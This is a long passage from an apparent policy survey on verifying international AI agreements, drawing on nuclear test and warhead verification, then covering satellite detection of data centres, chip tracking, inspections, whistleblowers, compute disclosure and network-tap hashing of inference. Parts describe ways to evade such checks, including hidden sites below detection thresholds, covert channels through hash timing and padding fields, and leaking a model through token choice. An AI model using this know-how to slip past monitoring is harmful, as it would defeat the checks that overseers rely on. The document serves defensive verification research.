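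The political effect came faster than the scientific one. Soviet leaders, who had long treated foreign monitoring as espionage, had now allowed American instruments near their main nuclear test site. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, its first such binding vote. NRDC partly credited its project for the vote, but the provision did not survive negotiations with the Senate. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, while continuing to complain that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. A consortium of American universities took up the work in 1988, with the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy as partners, and by 1993 the plan was for about 20 stations across the former Soviet Union.

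### Each side measures the other's bomb

Washington's preferred method, CORRTEX, required instruments at the test site. Before a test, a crew drilled a second hole about ten metres from the one that held the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. Equipment on the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened, which showed how fast the shock wave was expanding. Analysts then calculated the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The Reagan administration said the result would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

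In a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project, President Reagan called this method a direct measurement and the most accurate one available. Van der Vink and Paine object that it also infers the yield from the movement of rock. An error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For one American explosion with an announced yield of 62 kilotons, the method gave an average of 110 kilotons when analysts used a wide stretch of the recording and 60 when they used the correct, narrower stretch. They knew which stretch to use from earlier tests in similar rock.

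Seismic estimates could also become more accurate. Averaging three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, reduces the random error to a factor of about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismic estimates to be about as accurate as CORRTEX if they were calibrated and used stations inside the Soviet Union. Seismic monitoring could also detect a secret test, which CORRTEX could not because it needs a hole drilled beforehand.

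The two governments could not agree on a method, so they decided to try both. Under a December 1987 pact, each would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. They called the project the Joint Verification Experiment. Weapons scientists from both countries worked out the details in Geneva, then shipped their equipment and set it up side by side. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

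CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, using the method that American officials had dismissed, had measured 140, as planned. The State Department said that the test was within the limit, and it may well have been. The Americans had always allowed for an error of 30%, which could turn a lawful explosion into a reading of 160. Some American officials would probably have been more concerned if a Soviet test had produced the same reading.

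Seismologists then estimated the Semipalatinsk explosion from their own recordings. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, obtained 113 kilotons, very close to the measurements made at the site. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, obtained 118 kilotons from four stations within 750 kilometres. Two explosions are too few to establish how often a method fails, but the close agreement made it hard to keep calling seismology unreliable. In a statement on the day of the second test (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House drew the conclusion it had wanted from the start, that the experiments had shown CORRTEX was effective and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use.

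The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, together with new and much longer verification rules, and it came into force that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, attributes this to the experiment's success. Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that the real obstacle was political rather than technical, because the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing and found the argument over methods a useful way to delay them. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials liked CORRTEX because it would be irrelevant to a complete ban. By 1990 the Cold War was also ending. The experiment probably did more to let politicians change their position than to change their beliefs about seismology.

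The Joint Verification Experiment gave the treaty's negotiators procedures that both countries' crews had already used. Many participants valued the personal contact more than the procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, recalled in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* that the teams had built trust step by step. Thirty years later the veterans exchanged warm letters, but neither government marked the anniversary, according to the centre's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

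### A box that both sides have to trust

An inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead by measuring the radiation coming out of it, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the warhead's design, a problem that monitoring test explosions largely avoids. To prevent this, inspectors can use an information barrier, which is a radiation detector and a small computer inside a shielded case. The computer compares the full measurement with a rule that both sides have agreed on and turns on a green or red light to show the result. The device then erases the measurement without anyone seeing it.

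The rule can take two forms. An attribute check tests whether the object has certain general properties, such as containing weapons-grade plutonium and having more than a set mass of it. A template check tests whether the object matches another that both sides accept as a genuine warhead. Template checks are harder to cheat, but someone has to establish that the first object was real, and either store its secret reference measurement or repeat the measurement each time.

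The host worries that the measuring box will store or transmit the secret, while the inspector worries that it will show green whatever is inside the container. Either side would trust a box it supplied itself, but the other side would then have no reason to believe it. Examining the box after use doesn't solve this, because the host will not let it leave the site once it has measured a warhead.

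Joint design is part of the answer, and so is random choice. The two sides build several identical copies of the equipment, and the inspector picks some at random to take apart and another to use. Suppose the host has altered five of ten copies. If the inspector takes apart two, the chance of finding at least one altered copy is 78%. If the host has altered only one, the inspector will probably miss it, but the chance that it is the copy in use is only one in ten. This assumes that the inspector would recognise an alteration on seeing it.

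The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to be able to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its classified shape or composition. Engineers demonstrated attribute checks behind information barriers, and lawyers drafted a model agreement. By the end, the participants considered the main technical questions close to solved, but the two governments never put the system into use.

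Britain and Norway began a similar project, the UK-Norway Initiative, in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any, so a leak of design information could have put both countries in breach of the treaty. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host, British specialists playing the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source standing in for the warhead. Their engineers also designed and built an information barrier together. The project showed that a country without nuclear weapons could help develop the checks without learning how to make a bomb. But the partners did not consider the inspector's problem solved, because it was still difficult to show that equipment kept in the host's building was the same equipment both sides had approved.

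### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

A box that never holds the secret would be safer. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this that borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, compares their proposal to laying a photographic negative over its positive.

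Suppose a beam of neutrons passes through a genuine warhead, and 300 of them reach a particular detector behind it. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, so that it reads 1,000 after the beam passes through a second, identical warhead. The host preloads every other detector with its own secret number, chosen so that a genuine warhead produces 1,000 everywhere. The inspector sees a uniform grey image with no trace of the design. If the second object is a fake that lets 400 neutrons through at that spot, the detector reads 1,100 and the image is no longer uniform.

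The host might prepare one set of detectors to suit the genuine warhead and another for the fake, so the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. A cheating host then has at most a 50% chance of passing one round, about 3% for five rounds and less than 0.1% for ten. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested the idea with patterns of metal cubes in place of warheads. Because the method shows only that two objects are alike, the inspector still needs a reference warhead that is certainly genuine, and might get one by choosing it at random from a deployed missile.

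Other researchers have applied the same idea to records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system in which a state commits to secret data about its warheads and later proves that the data comply with the treaty, without revealing the data. To keep the state from changing the records later, the system combines hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of data. One of these functions is a Russian standard, and combining them means that neither country has to rely solely on the other's. The prototype has run only in simulation, and it cannot check whether the records match the real warheads.

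In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried to make inspection equipment easier to trust by using old hardware. They described an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has about 3,500 transistors, few enough for specialists to trace the whole circuit under a microscope. Chips made decades ago also predate any plan to use them in an inspection, so it is hard to see how anyone could have sabotaged them for that purpose. The prototype could measure a radioactive source and compare it with a stored template. Someone could still tamper with the finished device, but using old chips gives both sides less to examine.

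### How much of this applies to computing?

People who work on AI verification often cite these cases. Amodo models its approach on the Joint Verification Experiment and Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting nuclear tests. Harack and colleagues point to the new ways of checking missiles that helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, drew on past cooperation in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026) to consider how the two countries could develop checking tools that both would trust.

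Of the practices used in nuclear arms control, joint design of inspection equipment transfers best to AI. It was needed in warhead inspection because one party held the secret, the other needed to check a claim about it, and neither would accept a device that the other had built alone. A Prover and a Verifier are in the same position at a data centre.

Rehearsing the checks should work for AI too, and the nuclear record suggests doing it before anyone has made an accusation. Each country might use its own equipment to estimate the size of an agreed computation in the other's data centre, where the host already knows the answer. The Nevada test shows why the two sides should agree in advance how to treat an error. A reading slightly over the limit did no harm there because everyone expected that it might happen. During a crisis, the same reading from untested equipment could look like proof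 of cheating.

Simple equipment helps only in part. A leading AI chip has more than a hundred billion transistors, too many for inspectors to trace under a microscope. States could still place a simple measuring device beside the chips, but it would capture less of the computation and so provide weaker evidence about it.

The biggest difference from nuclear testing is that a computation produces no seismic waves. A seismic array in Norway detected a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, and Sykes and Cifuentes could dispute their own government's accusations without visiting Kazakhstan. Nobody can monitor a training run from that distance, so independent scientists would need permission to measure anything useful from a company or a government, which could later withdraw it.

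Showing that two warheads are alike took neutron beams and secretly loaded detectors, but anyone with two files can compare their hashes in moments. The hard part is showing that the file with the right hash is the one running. Deletion is also hard to verify. Inspectors can watch a warhead being dismantled, but files are easy to copy, so confirming that a state has deleted one copy of a model is little evidence that it has deleted the others.

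Software also changes much faster than the geology of a test site. The correction for Semipalatinsk was the same in 1988 as in 1976, so every measurement added to what seismologists knew. AI developers change their chips, code and training methods within months, so a device that passed a joint trial one year might give wrong results for the next year's computations. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a limit that existing methods could check, installing a network good enough for a stricter one, and lowering the limit as experience accumulated. States could introduce AI checks in the same gradual way, but they would have to repeat the trials as the technology changed. A 150-kiloton explosion is as large now as it was in 1974, but states would have to keep revising any ceiling on computation as algorithms improved.

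## What can be learned from satellites, records, inspectors and insiders?

A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Somebody made, sold and delivered its chips, and its staff know something about what it does. A Verifier can learn from all of this without putting a new device inside the rival's computers. Most of the evidence concerns undeclared computing, either in hidden data centres or in known ones that do more than their owners report. It reveals much less about the models themselves.

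### Finding a data centre from outside

A state can photograph a rival's territory from space without asking permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that analysts recognise a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. The paper measures a site's size in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled equipment, but it can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or hotel, which makes it much harder to identify.

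The figure of 10,000 comes from a single project, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish the smallest size that can be detected, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a Verifier could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

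At typical efficiency, a site with 10,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁵ operations in about a month. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk. A draft treaty that Aaron Scher and others published in 2025 would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, a threshold too low for satellites to help enforce.

Infrared cameras can also detect a site's waste heat. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early survey of ten methods, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) considered this particularly promising because heat is hard to mask. But heat shows only that machines are running.

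Electricity records give similar evidence, if the utility company cooperates or spies obtain them. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and at least 10,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. The Verifier could therefore use a list of heavy users to decide where to check, but would still have to find out what each site is used for.

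Power use can help to test a declaration about a known data centre. If the owner reported that half the chips had been idle all month but the site drew nearly full power, something would be wrong with the report. Yet power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). No published study has measured how often this kind of detection would raise a false alarm, and without that rate a Verifier can't tell how seriously to take an alert.

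### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so the total number of chips may matter more than the size of any building. New chips are also easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

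Chips already in use are a harder problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total, partly because it includes only sites that researchers could confirm from public sources. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the 4.5 million. That remainder is a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, a hundred times the size of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find.

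Customs and financial records can reveal unusual purchases, such as a surge in imports that a region's declared data centres do not explain. Ansari considers trade data analysis ready to use. This method works less well for a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does.

A registry would go further by giving each chip a number and recording its movements from the factory to the scrapyard. If it included every new chip, states would have to search for hidden computing only once, when the agreement began. They would still need a reason to believe each other's entries. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that states enforce the tracking properly at home and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

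Some chips could help confirm their own recorded locations. Many AI chips contain a secret key that they can use to sign a reply to a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. The servers therefore have to be fairly close to where the chips are meant to be.

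In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the United States could introduce location checks on exported AI chips in about a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of these checks. The cost is uncertain but small. Although both papers cite the same earlier study, Ansari puts the cost below $1 million over several years, while Avellar and Grunewald put the software alone at up to $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

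Avellar and Grunewald also propose a simpler test. An agency would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office, such as a US embassy. If 5% of a large shipment had gone elsewhere, a request for 50 chips would include at least one missing chip about 92% of the time. The burden on owners would be light, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One American computing centre replaced about nine a year for every 2,000 chips.

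These proposals are meant to catch smugglers. A rival state would be harder to check because it can study its own chips for years and controls the networks around them. Scher and Thiergart warn that chips would probably need stronger protection for their secret keys. China would also have to agree to the checks, and it already suspects American chips of containing tracking features. It is unlikely to want to send its own best chips to an American embassy. Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is, so a chip in an approved building could still be training a forbidden model.

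### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry and install cameras to show whether anyone removes chips. Scher and Thiergart say that these inspections could begin immediately and that such access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. Inspections would help the Verifier account for the known data centres, provided the inspectors already had a reliable list of what should be there.

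Inspectors would also have to check that the machines work. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied serial numbers replaced the missing servers during an inspection, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

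Video is cheaper and less intrusive. Fixed cameras can watch a server room continuously, or an auditor can direct a staff member through the building on a live video call. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as only moderately effective because AI can now produce convincing fake video. They suggest that auditors give unpredictable instructions during calls, and that fixed cameras be paired with laser scanners that detect movement independently.

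Visits to declared sites can create false confidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections focused on facilities that states had reported, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. The agency now uses a much wider range of information about each state. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. A similar right would help inspectors check for hidden data centres. But no member has demanded such an inspection under the convention since it took effect in 1997, so there is no record of how a major power would respond.

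### Asking the people who know

Insiders can provide evidence on all four of the Verifier's questions. An engineer might know of a secret data centre, but might also know things that no satellite or chip count could reveal, such as that a developer faked a test result or deployed a different model from the one it had tested.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. The model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case, three people shared $83 million for reporting misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. But they were reporting a company to their own government, whereas someone who exposed a secret state project would be reporting their own government to foreigners and might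 go to prison.

Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This would help people who could get out of the country, but they might still have to leave parents or friends within the state's reach. The accused government could also easily claim that the witness had invented the story to obtain a new life abroad. Wasil and colleagues note that whistleblowers' reports may be incomplete, biased or false, and recommend checking them against inspections and financial records.

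A state might also stop its employees from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose regular interviews, so that staff don't have to make contact themselves. Routinely interviewing many people would also make it harder to work out who had revealed something. Scher warns that foreign inspectors might mistreat the people they question, and suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee the interview. An official in the room might prevent mistreatment, but would also discourage the researcher from mentioning a secret programme.

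Insiders matter most if an agreement restricts AI research itself, which some proposals would do because better algorithms can undo the effect of a limit on compute. Scher lists 28 ways to verify such a restriction. Satellites would contribute little, because about half of the new techniques behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. But proving that a technique works at full scale takes far more chips, so inspectors could check training runs at the large known data centres for undeclared methods.

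The researchers are also easier to find than their experiments. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable systems. Inspectors could interview them. Inspectors could also work full-time inside the main companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Automated tools could search the companies' code for forbidden work and report only what they found. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of these measures for surveillance or political repression.

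Detection through insiders depends on people doing the research. As AI systems take over more of it, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer could report it. Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult problem because, once AI does the research, a project would need only chips.

### How ready are the methods?

The 2026 papers are more optimistic than Wasil and colleagues were in 2024, but they do not all measure the same thing. Ansari rates how close a method is to use, while Avellar and Grunewald also rate how well it would work against people who evade export controls.

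| Method | Wasil and colleagues (2024) | Ansari (2026) | Avellar and Grunewald (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | Exists, but little work connects it to AI | Ready for rough detection; identifying AI is near-term | Not rated |
| Trade records | Already in use for chip exports | Ready | Low effectiveness for document checks |
| Location checks | Hardware needs further research | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | High effectiveness |
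| Site inspections | Expertise exists, but standards do not | Ready | High effectiveness |
| Whistleblowers | Used in other fields | Not rated | Not rated |

The clearest change is in how chips' locations would be checked. Wasil and colleagues expected tracking to require new hardware and to cover only chips made after an agreement. The later papers rely on features that chips such as the H100 already have and that a software update could put to use.

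The disagreement about inspections is mostly over what inspectors would do. Ansari says they can already count chips. Wasil and colleagues envisaged visits that would also check chip logs and training records, but nobody had settled what standards to apply. Ansari also reports that the most demanding kind of AI audit, which would look for active deception, is not yet feasible.

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most, such as counting operations on the chip itself, are also the least developed.

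### Could companies disclose how they use their compute?

Cloud companies already record which customers use their chips and for how long, so that they can bill them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI developers similarly log all their computing jobs, sort them into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would then verify the totals. The aim is to let a company prove that it is slowing down by moving compute away from work that makes its models more capable.

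Their illustrative disclosure divides a company's compute as follows:

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first category is deliberately broad. It includes experiments, data preparation, training, and any work that improves both safety and capabilities. The company's own use of its models also counts if it serves those ends. Since it will often be hard to decide whether a project belongs in the category, each disclosure would describe a random sample of the projects the company had placed outside it.

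Lifland explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that the auditor must check both that the company divides its visible computing power as it says and that it has no more hidden elsewhere.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is an estimate rather than a trial result, and in the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

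An error of 6% could be tolerable or serious, depending on the promise. Larsen and Dean discuss a cap of 15% on capabilities work. If the error is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, a difference of 60,000 chips for a developer with a million H100s. That would still be a large drop from the 66% in their example, so the disclosure could show that the company had slowed down a great deal, but not that it had kept to the cap.

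Rival states would find it harder to agree on an auditor, because the logs would identify users, models and datasets and would include many transcripts. Network taps or other sensors might provide independent evidence, but they would require installing new equipment in the data centre.

### Which promises could these methods support?

A promise to shut down a data centre would be the easiest to verify. Inspectors could watch the operator cut the power, cameras could show that the chips stayed where they were, and satellites could confirm that the site had cooled. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt, because it works even if nobody understands what the chips were doing. States could also verify with some confidence that a declared site holds no more than an agreed number of chips, or that a chip factory has stopped production.

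A state's promise that it has no secret data centres would be credible only for data centres above a certain size. A state hiding a site with 100,000 H100s would probably have good reason to fear discovery through the combination of satellites, power records, chip tracking and insiders. To find a site with 1,000, the Verifier would depend heavily on chip records and on someone revealing it.

The promise to test every large model before wide release would remain mostly unverified. Inspectors might confirm where the chips were, but unless an insider came forward, they would have little evidence that the tests were genuine or that the tested model was the one the public was using. A rule that allowed data centres to run finished models but not to train new ones would be similarly hard to verify, since the same chips can do both.

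States that wanted to stop training today might therefore have to stop many other uses of AI too. David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Hospitals, businesses and government offices would lose the AI services they use. Better tools for checking what chips are doing would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

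## How could a data centre show what it computed without giving up its secrets?

A complete record of what a data centre's chips had done would let a Verifier answer most of its questions. But it would also contain customers' private conversations and the owner's most valuable models, so no state would hand it to a rival. Researchers have proposed a compromise in which the Prover keeps the record, the Verifier gets evidence that would expose any later change to it, and the two sides check a small random part of it in a place that protects the contents.

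*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for the recording half of such a scheme. The design has not been deployed, but the group has simulated part of it in software and expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Most of the parts already exist, because stock exchanges and military networks use similar equipment to record or filter traffic.

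### One question's path through the data centre

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request arrives encrypted, and the data centre decrypts it at the entrance. The request then passes through a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints data travelling along a cable, before it reaches the chips. The tap computes a hash of the request, a fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character. The chips generate an answer, and the tap hashes that too as it leaves.

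The answer goes out in small packets, each carrying perhaps one token (a word or part of a word). The tap hashes the packets in groups. In one example from the paper, each group has 150 packets, so if one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second.

The Prover stores the full text, with an index of the questions and answers that belong to each hash. The Verifier receives the hashes and records when each one arrived. If the Prover later changed a stored answer, the answer would no longer match the hash the Verifier held.

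Later, the Verifier picks a hash at random and asks the Prover to account for it. The Prover sends the matching questions and answers to a separate computing facility that both sides have inspected. Computers there check whether the text produces the same hash, then run the declared model on the same questions to see whether it gives the recorded answers. The Verifier learns whether the record passed, but never sees the questions, the answers or the model.

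One successful check is little evidence about the data centre as a whole, but many checks together can show that nearly all the recorded work was genuine. If that work also took nearly all the chips' time, too little time was left for a large violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting and warn that the last step is hard to establish. If a site with 100,000 chips declared 7% of its compute idle, as in Dean and Larsen's example, the idle share would equal the capacity of 7,000 chips running continuously, so the Verifier would want evidence that it really went unused.

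The taps in this design also record only the traffic that enters or leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues planned for a site that answers customers' questions, which produces a lot of traffic, but a training run could go on inside for weeks and send out almost nothing. The taps are meant to stop the Prover from getting the finished model, or any other result, out of the building unnoticed, not to prevent the training. Further taps between the machines inside could record more of the training.

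### Why the Verifier gets only hashes

Nobody can recover a text from its hash, but someone who suspects what the text says can hash their guess and see whether it matches. Language models choose from roughly 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in a standard message, the Verifier could try them all and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in a month, one specialised chip could find any sensible sequence of up to about seven tokens. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message. Hashing a hundred packets together would also solve the problem.

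The Prover still has to know that only hashes are leaving, because the processor that computes them for the Verifier handles the Prover's unencrypted data. In this design, the processor's output travels down a single optical fibre fitted with a passive splitter, a piece of glass that diverts part of the light into a second fibre. The Prover receives this copy, computes the same hashes from its own records and compares the two, which would immediately reveal any additional data.

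A compromised processor might instead send a message through the timing of the hashes. To prevent this, the hashes pass through another device, controlled by the Prover, that releases them on a fixed schedule. The Prover might use this device to alter the hashes, so a second splitter placed after it lets the Verifier check that they are unchanged.

Each side therefore relies only on processors it supplied itself and some glass that does no computing. Nobody has to prove to both governments that a modern chip contains nothing hidden. The same difficulty affects the security features built into AI chips. In 2025, Harack and colleagues left open whether two independently designed systems, neither trusted by both sides, could do this job together. The new design suggests that they could, at least on paper.

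Outgoing network messages have parts that carry no content and that the sender can fill in freely, so the Prover could use them to smuggle information out. The gateway overwrites these parts with random numbers. But whoever chose the numbers could use them as a code, so the two sides choose them together. Each side's device fixes a number in secret, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them into one that neither side could have predicted.

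### How many records does the Verifier need to check?

If a fraction p of the records is false and the Verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In the example that Cankaya and colleagues give, the Prover has misreported 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 challenges, the Verifier has a 96% chance of catching this. With 320 challenges, the chance falls to about 27%. The same formula gives the other figures here:

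| Share of records that are false | 320 challenges | 3,200 challenges | 32,000 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a huge site needs no more challenges than a small one. The challenges also take little computing. If each hash covers 150 tokens, 3,200 challenges cover 480,000 tokens, which a single chip could generate in four minutes at the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume.

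A Verifier's chance of detecting misreporting grows as it makes more challenges. At 320 challenges a month, the chance would reach 96% after ten months if the misreporting continued at the same rate. It would be only 62% after three months, which might be long enough to train a model.

All these figures are for a check that false records always fail and honest records always pass. If half of the false records passed, 3,200 challenges would catch 0.1% misreporting 80% of the time instead of 96%. If one honest record in a thousand failed, 3,200 challenges would produce about three false alarms, as many failures as the Verifier would expect from real misreporting of 0.1%.

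The formula also does not account for unrecorded work or for how much harm a false record could conceal. One false record among a million might hide something serious, and 3,200 challenges would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that an imperfect chance of detection may still deter cheating, because a state has to evade detection every time to keep its cheating secret. But a failed check might result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If the Prover can always blame a malfunction, getting caught will have little consequence for it, and if the Verifier treats every bug as a violation, the agreement will collapse. The draft therefore calls for tests to find out which false alarms are typical. It also calls for an agreed series of steps, each disclosing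 more than the last, that ultimately establishes whether the cause was an error or bad faith.

### Why the same model can give two different answers

Some honest records will fail if the facility demands an exact match. Computers round their results, so the order of calculations can change the answer. If a machine kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 would give 1,010. An AI chip makes much smaller rounding errors, and the order in which it adds numbers can depend on how many other customers it is serving.

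These errors sometimes change a word, and every later word may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times with its random choices switched off and produced 80 different outputs.

Their own method allows for this by scoring the recorded answer instead of trying to reproduce it. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the Prover has to draw those random numbers from an agreed starting point, called a seed, the Verifier can generate exactly the same ones. The Verifier's computer reads the whole recorded answer in one pass, which is faster than writing it, and works out which token it would have picked at each position. It then computes a gap:

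gap = (total for the token the Verifier would pick) − (total for the token the Prover recorded)

If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. If the Verifier's computer gives "agreement" a total of 12.31 and the recorded token "contract" a total of 12.30, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3 would suggest a different model or different settings. The Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens before drawing a conclusion.

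Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three openly available models, with about a million tokens for each model and set-up. In the honest set-ups, the right model ran on different chips or software. In the other set-ups, they changed one thing, such as the seed, the degree of randomness or the precision of the model's numbers. Over 98% of the tokens in honest runs matched exactly. But if each token had a 98% chance of matching, only about 5% of 150-token answers would match in full.

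The method could distinguish the real model from a version with its numbers rounded to four bits to save computing power, almost perfectly and within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because over 95% of the tokens often still matched the real model's. A second method compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations instead of its choice of tokens. It needs no shared seed, and two tokens were enough to detect the four-bit version. But it cannot show that the model chose the recorded words, since a Prover could run the right model over text from another source.

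Mixing chips weakened the results. When the honest runs came from two generations of Nvidia chip, the main method could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in randomness in the largest of the three models. A different way of combining the gaps restored most of the performance. A check between the United States and China might have to compare Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, which this study did not try. The models were also small, with at most 30 billion parameters. The faults resembled those of a careless or cost-cutting company more than those of a state with a plan to deceive.

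Any tolerance for honest differences also lets a dishonest Prover hide some information in its choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that it could hide 0.1 bits per token even after checks like these. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips writing at full speed could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the Prover controls every answer, but they still consider it by far the largest remaining leak in their design.

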